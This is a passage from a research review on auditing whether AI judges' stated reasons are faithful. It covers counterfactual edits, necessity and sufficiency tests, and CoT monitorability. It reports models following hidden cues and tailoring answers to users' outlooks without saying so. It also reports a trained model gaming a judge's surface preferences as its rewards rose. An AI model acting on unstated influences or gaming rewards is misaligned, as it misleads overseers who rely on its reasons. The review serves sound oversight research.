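People found the reasons even more consistent with the wrong verdicts. Annotators read a sample of reasons in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the responses. They inferred the judge's verdict from the reasons for wrong verdicts 87% of the time, and the correct verdict 2% of the time. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from one annotator's preference, which a second person had reviewed, so some of these verdicts may be defensible.

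A reason can be faithful even if the verdict it supports is wrong. If a judge approves the nurse's message because "it will comfort the family", that reason may have determined its verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues' test shows whether a reason fits the verdict, but only the pattern of verdicts across many cases can suggest whether the judge relied on that reason. A developer can still use the test to find obvious failures, such as a reason that argues for the opposite verdict.

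Asking for reasons didn't reliably improve the verdicts either. On a 0-to-100 measure of agreement with people, it raised the average score by 1.4 points when judges considered all five criteria together and lowered it by 1.5 when they considered them separately.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

Researchers can check a judge's reasons for a right verdict by planting a known error in one of the answers. For *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers in which one contained a single error, such as an invented fact or a missing exception. Seven judges chose the better answer in each pair and explained why in two to four sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read 100 explanations of right verdicts from each judge and decided whether each one identified the error.

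Of the 700 explanations, 78 (11%) were initially counted as not identifying the error. Some named a different flaw, and others may have said only that one answer was more accurate. A human reviewer found that ten of the 78 had identified the error, which leaves just under 10%. The reviewer could see Claude's decisions, which may have influenced the review.

The rate seems higher on difficult pairs, but the evidence is limited. Among pairs that at least one judge got wrong, the share of correct verdicts whose explanation identified the error ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 95% interval for Gemini is 11% to 78%, so the figures are too imprecise to rank the judges.

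The problem is more common when the right reason is a matter of judgment. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of responses to someone who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic response to a cold, clinical one, but does so because the sympathetic one uses bullet points. On a set of human preferences, GPT-5 with thinking gave a reason that didn't match the reference reason in 11.7% of its correct verdicts, and RRM-32B, a model built for judging, did so in 59.0% of its own.

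The reference reasons are imperfect. Gemini 3 Pro combined several people's comments into one reference reason for each pair, then decided whether the judges' reasons matched it. Gemini 3 Pro also got the best score of any judge, 5.6%, which may partly reflect a preference for its own way of reasoning. A judge can also have a good reason that differs from the reference.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used people's reasons more directly. It split each explanation into separate points and counted how many a judge recovered. Even the best models recovered only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini recovered nearly 50% fewer of the points. In one case, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters. o3 found that one response exceeded the limit, while o3-mini chose the other because its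 heading included the words "Under 100 Characters".

A judge that gives wrong reasons can harm a model trained on its verdicts. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, once with RRM-32B as the judge and once with Qwen3-14B. The two judges were almost equally accurate on three standard tests, but Qwen3-14B gave mismatched reasons less often (40.0% against 59.0% on the human preferences). The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its rewards rose, probably because it had learned to produce the surface features that RRM-32B rewarded. The study compared only two judges, which also differed in size and training, so the mismatched reasons may not explain the whole difference.

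Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse, as it did for Qwen3-14B, whose share of mismatched reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues instead rewarded the judge only if both its verdict and its reason matched the reference, the share fell to 29.2%, with slightly better accuracy. But this training rewards the judge for writing the expected reason even if that reason doesn't determine the verdict. A judge could learn to write "the family would be misled" and still decide by who is asking, so a developer should fit a model to the judge's verdicts again after training.

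## Changing a feature to see whether the verdict moves

A statistical model fitted to many verdicts shows which features tend to go with which verdicts. To find out whether a feature caused a particular verdict, a developer has to change that feature and ask the judge again. Four kinds of edit test different steps of the process.

| Edit | In the nurse case | What a changed verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
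| Remove a stated feature from the case | The patient is comfortable, so the message is true | The verdict depended on that feature, or on something that changed with it |
| Change only a surface feature | The patient is "too breathless to sleep" instead of "in pain" | The verdict depended on something that shouldn't count |
| Alter the judge's saved notes and leave the case alone | "Message true: no" becomes "yes" | The judge used its notes |
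| Swap the annotation on a precedent | The note on A calls the patient's agreement "necessary" instead of "welcome" | The judge used the annotation |

An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, because the judge may have ignored the feature or had another reason that was enough by itself.

### Changing one thing at a time

Replacing "in pain" with "comfortable" changes both deciding features. The nurse's message becomes true, and the patient now agrees to it because he wants his family to know that he is comfortable. To change only the truth of the message, the case should say that the patient is comfortable but wants his condition kept private. To change only his agreement, it should say that he is in pain but has asked the nurse to tell his family he is comfortable.

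A language model can write many such edits. The prompt in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) lists the concepts in a question and marks which to change and which to keep. The model makes the edit, comments on any contradictions it created, and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the new version is coherent. A person should still read a sample, because a model could easily miss that the patient's wishes have changed along with his condition.

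The developer also needs to know how often the verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked five open models whether a country had violated a person's human rights, then reworded the question without changing its meaning. Between 14% and 23% of the verdicts changed. The developer can conclude that a stated feature affects the verdict only if removing it changes verdicts more often than this kind of rewording does.

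### A small audit

Suppose a developer writes 100 variants of the nurse's request. Four judges reject all of them and give the same reason, that the message is false. The developer makes five edits to each request and counts how many verdicts change to "acceptable". These counts are invented, and each column heading states what that judge actually objects to. With 100 requests, each count is also the flip rate in per cent.

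| Edit | False message or no agreement | False message | No agreement | The word "pain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences reordered | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Stated feature: message true, patient still objects | 6 | 91 | 5 | 88 |
| Unstated feature: patient agrees, message still false | 7 | 4 | 90 | 6 |
| Both of these features | 94 | 93 | 95 | 90 |
| Surface feature: "too breathless to sleep" | 4 | 5 | 4 | 83 |

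The judge that objects only to false messages gave a faithful reason, since making the message true changed 91 verdicts and reordering the sentences changed 5. Its verdicts can still be wrong. If a message must be true and have the patient's agreement to be acceptable, this judge wrongly approves true news that the patient wants kept private.

The judge that objects only to a lack of agreement gave an unfaithful reason. Making the message true changed 5 verdicts, close to the 3 that changed after reordering. Changing whether the patient agreed changed 90, though the judge never mentioned agreement.

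The judge that reacts to the word "pain" would pass an audit that tested only its stated reason. Making the patient comfortable changed 88 verdicts because it also removed the word. The surface edit reveals the problem because it changed 83 verdicts even though the message was still false and the patient still objected.

It isn't enough to check that surface edits have no effect, because a judge that rejects everything would pass. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two rates for each judge:

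*S* = the share of verdicts that stay the same after edits that don't change the right verdict

*R* = the share of verdicts that change after edits that do change the right verdict

Chen and colleagues do not report *R* without *S*, because only high scores on both are a good sign. A judge can get *R* = 1 by changing its verdict after every edit, but then *S* = 0. If it always gives the same verdict, *S* = 1 and *R* = 0.

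One study tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims go beyond the evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right verdict, such as extending a claim about one river basin to all basins. At settings where the judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after edits that didn't matter, they changed only 31.9% after edits that did. They were also 12 points better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more situations than when it made the claim sound more certain. These edits were small and the distinctions subtle, so judges may well do better when a message changes from false to true.

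### When several reasons are each enough

Two judges in the audit almost never changed their verdict when the message became true. The first objects to either a false message or a lack of agreement, and the second objects only to a lack of agreement. When the patient agrees to the false message, falsehood is the only problem left, and the first judge still rejects 93 of the 100 requests while the second rejects 10.

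For the first judge, falsehood is sufficient for rejection but not necessary, because the patient's objection would have led to the same verdict on its own. The reason the judge gave was accurate but incomplete. An audit that removes one feature at a time would wrongly group this judge with the one that ignores falsehood. The developer can avoid this mistake by also removing features together and testing each one alone.

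Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, used both tests on eight model settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. They scored each feature as follows:

necessity = the share of trials in which the output changes when only that feature changes

sufficiency = the share of trials in which the output stays the same when that feature remains and the other changeable features are removed

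In one task, models rated how risky a prompt was on a scale from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as an attempt to get around a model's safeguards or a request for illegal advice. The models also named the three kinds of risk that most influenced their rating. In 26% of comparisons, a risk they hadn't named scored higher on necessity than the weakest one they had named. For sufficiency, the figure was 9%.

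When attempts to get around safeguards were present, the models cited them more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. A judge might likewise cite dishonesty because it sounds like the most serious problem in the case, even if other features affected the verdict more.

In the other task, the models matched clients with financial advisers and named the three client features that mattered most. An unnamed feature outscored the weakest named one in about 58% of comparisons on either measure. The test is demanding because it compares the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed features with the lowest-scoring of three named ones, and each score is based on only three trials. More reasoning helped in part. For GPT-5.4, omissions measured by sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at high effort, but its ranking of the features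 didn't steadily improve.

### A true reason that doesn't help

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied decisions with several sufficient reasons, using programs whose grounds for every decision are known exactly. The programs applied rules for food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. Language models then explained why a program had denied a request.

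In one example, a family applied for public housing. Its assets were above the limit and it owned a home it could live in, and either fact was enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B's explanation, that the assets were too high, was correct. If the family had reduced its assets and applied again, the program would still have denied the application because of the home.

The general rule is short. Let *R*₁, …, *Rₘ* be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for the denial, and *C* the set of facts that an explanation cites and the person could change without asking for something else. Some change to the cited facts can reverse the denial exactly when

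*C* ∩ *Rᵢ* ≠ ∅ for every *i*

The explanation has to cite at least one fact from every independent reason. For the nurse's request, *R*₁ contains the falsehood and *R*₂ contains the patient's objection. An explanation that cites only the falsehood leaves out *R*₂, so making the message true wouldn't be enough to change the verdict.

Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. For denials selected for having several reasons, the share of explanations that could lead to a reversal ranged from 23% to 99% across models. The five closed models reached 92% to 99%, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters reached 23% to 70%. Even the closed models did worse when there were more reasons, averaging 84% on denials with four or more independent reasons.

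These figures are generous because an explanation counts as useful if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the denial. The exact changes recommended by three small open models reversed the denial only 17% to 21% of the time.

Three AI judges then rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows how often they rated the reasons correct (4 or 5) and how well two of their ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones. The separation score (AUROC) is the chance that a random useful explanation gets a higher rating than a random useless one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

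| Judge | Rated the reasons correct | Separation when asked whether the reasons are correct | Separation when asked whether acting on them would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The first question fails because a true reason stays true even when other reasons also apply. The family's assets were too high, so a judge had no grounds to mark the explanation down. Two of the judges easily recognised the problem once they were asked about the outcome.

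A reviewer of an AI judge's reasons should therefore ask whether the verdict would change if only the stated features changed. The reviewer can't always tell by reading, because the rule an AI judge follows isn't written down as a housing agency's rules are. Someone has to edit the case and run it again to find out. These models were also explaining a program's decisions rather than their own, so a useless explanation here is incomplete but not unfaithful.

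When Arunkumar V asked for every rule that caused the denial, all 14 open models with room to improve gave more useful explanations, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference. A developer could apply the first remedy to a judge's prompt by asking the judge to list every feature that would be enough by itself for its verdict.

Some of the failures in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) may also have occurred because a decision had several sufficient reasons. In this study, models decided whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. The researchers took patients whom a model had rejected and edited their records so that its stated reasons no longer applied. A separate model discarded edits that created contradictions. GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning then changed its decision in 65%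 of cases, and GPT-5 in 59.5%. In the rest, the model may have relied on something it didn't state, or the patient may have been ineligible for another reason that it left out. Checking whether each edited patient was really eligible could distinguish between these explanations.

### Editing the judge's notes

Editing the judge's notes tests whether the judge uses them. The tester leaves the nurse's case unchanged, switches the saved answer for "message true" from "no" to "yes", and has the judge decide again.

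Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this test on 12 open models. They chose tasks in which a list fully determines the result, so every edit to the list has one correct outcome. In a chemistry task, for example, the model marked which steps a student had got right, and the weights of those steps added up to the grade. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked the model for the grade again.

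On three of the four tasks, the models' results matched their own lists about 18 to 23 percentage points more often than they matched both before and after an edit. The gap depended on whether the model needed the list. Qwen3-32B's results matched its own list 85% of the time in both chemistry and fact-checking. They matched both before and after the edit 75% of the time in chemistry, where the model had to add up the marks, but 50% of the time in fact-checking, where models can often reach a verdict straight from the claim.

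An AI judge that can still see the nurse's request is in the same position as the fact-checking models. The judge might be right to ignore an edited note that contradicts the case. But the models didn't seem to be resisting errors in this way, since they followed edits that made a correct list wrong more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the lists that needed correcting probably came from harder cases.

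Stronger instructions to use the list helped only a little, but the problem largely disappeared when the model passed the list to a tool that calculated the result, as in the bottleneck designs where a program computes the verdict. The models tested were small or old, and the Qwen models had their reasoning turned off, so current judges may follow edited notes better.

### Swapping a precedent's annotation

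To test the annotation on precedent A, a developer needs a new case whose verdict depends on it. The nurse's false message is a poor choice, because it is unacceptable whether or not agreement was necessary in A. A message containing true news that the patient wants kept private works better. The judge should reject this message if the annotation says that the patient's agreement was necessary, and accept it if the annotation says that agreement was welcome but not necessary. A judge that gives the same verdict with both annotations is relying on its own view of the case.

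The closest published tests change other parts of the prompt. Sadhu and colleagues gave six open models excerpts from US court decisions and asked which of five statements matched the holding. They then replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe". No model changed its answer in more than 22% of cases, and one never did. This doesn't show that the models ignored the precedent, because the surrounding text may have contained everything they needed. Replacing a case name also differs from changing an annotation, which contains the reason for the decision.

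Another test gave the models more information. The models had to say whether a contract contained a particular obligation, then whether it contained a different one. In the 12 cases where the right answers differed, the models changed their answer 50% to 67% of the time. They had usually named the obligation correctly in their reasoning. These rates are rough, with only 12 cases per model, and the edit changed the question as well as the authority.

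In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues reversed the criterion that a judge was applying to medical answers. Because the answers stayed the same, every verdict should have reversed too, but only 16.8% of verdicts on one model's answers and 32.2% on another's did. When they kept the criterion and reversed the answer, the verdict reversed in 37.7% of pairs.

The judge in that experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed versions, so bad edits may have caused some of the failures. A strong current judge would probably do far better, but a developer should still run a few hundred swaps on the chosen judge before spending weeks annotating precedents, in case the notes affect its verdicts just as little.

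### Predicting verdicts from explanations

A faithful reason should help an observer predict the judge's verdict on an altered case. If the judge rejects a message for the reason "the message is false", the observer should expect the judge to accept it once it is true. If the judge still rejects it because the patient objects, the reason has misled the observer.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured how much different explanations help an observer predict a model's answers. Three small models answered questions about short passages. The observer, GPT-5 mini, saw a question and the model's answer, and predicted how the same model would answer another question about the same passage. It made each prediction once with an explanation of the first answer and once without. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

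| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reason, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The model's reasoning, written before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Changing parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer revealed the influential sentences and words. A sentence found this way helped the observer much more than the reason the model gave afterward. When another model rewrote the same kind of evidence as a fluent explanation, the gain fell to about 2 points, so the benefit came from the evidence rather than from good writing.

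Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. Reasoning written by Llama improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18. The reasoning seems to have helped the observer understand the passage, which makes any competent model easier to predict. Some of it also came close to answering the second question. In one example, the reasoning stated that the passage didn't mention the office that the second question was about.

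A developer who tries this on an AI judge should include a control in which the observer reads another judge's explanation. Only the additional gain from the judge's own explanation is evidence that it describes that judge. The test should also use small edits to the same case, because Hong and Roth asked a new second question instead of altering the first.

### Influences that the judge doesn't mention

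A stated reason can also leave out something that influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers add a cue that shouldn't matter, see whether the answer shifts toward it, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). They added misleading features to prompts, for example by arranging the example questions so that an answer's position predicted whether it was correct. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned the features. A file of precedents has a similar pattern if every acceptable request in it comes from a nurse.

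*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the idea to models that reason before answering. Marioriyad and colleagues summarise its finding as models following hidden hints without acknowledging them. In their own experiments on AI judges, they used the dates and also labels that attributed a response to a person, an AI model or an unknown source. The judges favoured responses labelled as human and almost never mentioned the label in their reasons.

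Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest recent measurements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They tested 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions where the prompt revealed the user's outlook, such as utilitarian or duty-based ethics. This cue was either a direct summary of the outlook or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. It appeared in either the user's message or a tool result. When an answer matched the user's outlook, they checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

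All 15 models stated this decision less often when they had to infer the outlook, and less often when it came from a tool than from the user's message. The difference between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The researchers also measured how often, among all answers to prompts with a cue, the answer matched the outlook without any such statement. For every model, this was more common when the cue came from a tool than from the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points.

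This is a bad sign for a judge that retrieves unannotated precedents from a file, because it gets them through a tool and has to infer what the people who decided them valued. An annotation states this directly, so it might make the judge more open about what it is following, but the experiment didn't test that.

Each scenario had two sides, and answers took the side matching the cue 43% to 58% of the time. Some of those answers would probably have been the same without the cue, in which case the model had no tailoring to report. The absolute rates therefore probably understate how open the models are, but this affects comparisons between conditions less.

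*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more broadly to these tests because mentioning a cue is different from using it. A model may repeat a hint only to reject it. Automatic detection of acknowledgements is also unreliable. Human annotators agreed with only 36% of the acknowledgements that gpt-oss-20b flagged, and with 80% of those that GPT-4o flagged. An audit should therefore rely mainly on whether the verdict changes, and treat a missing mention as additional evidence.

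*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared hints that simply gave the answer with hints that required a calculation. Across eleven models, it replicated an earlier finding that when a model has to work something out to use a hint, the working tends to appear in its reasoning. But a judge doesn't need to work anything out to react to "nurse" or "pain". The surface features that cause spurious analogies can influence a verdict without leaving a trace in the reasoning, so a developer has to look for them by editing the case.

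### Features inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for features there instead of relying on what the model writes. Zhang and Ashley's classifiers read all 26 trade secret factors from three small models but did little better than word counts. The researchers also searched for individual internal features that track each factor, using sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activity as a combination of thousands of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. One well-chosen feature per factor separated passages with the factor from those without it at an average AUROC of about 0.95, and five features reached nearly 0.99. Five randomly picked features scored between 0.53 and 0.58.

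These features don't always match legal distinctions. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best indicator both that someone *could* learn the information by taking the product apart and that the defendant *had* done so. A developer who labelled it "reverse engineering" would have missed this difference, which can matter in court.

A factor that researchers can read from a model's activity isn't necessarily one that the model uses. The models in this experiment only read passages and never decided a case. An AI judge's activity could clearly show that the patient objects, even though the word "pain" determines the verdict.

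To show that the judge uses the sign, someone would have to suppress or amplify that internal feature and see whether the verdict changes. Zhang and Ashley leave this experiment for future work. It would have the same limitation as editing the case. If the verdict stayed at "unacceptable" after the sign that the patient objects was suppressed, his objection might have had no effect on the original verdict, or the message being false might have been enough to produce the same verdict without it.
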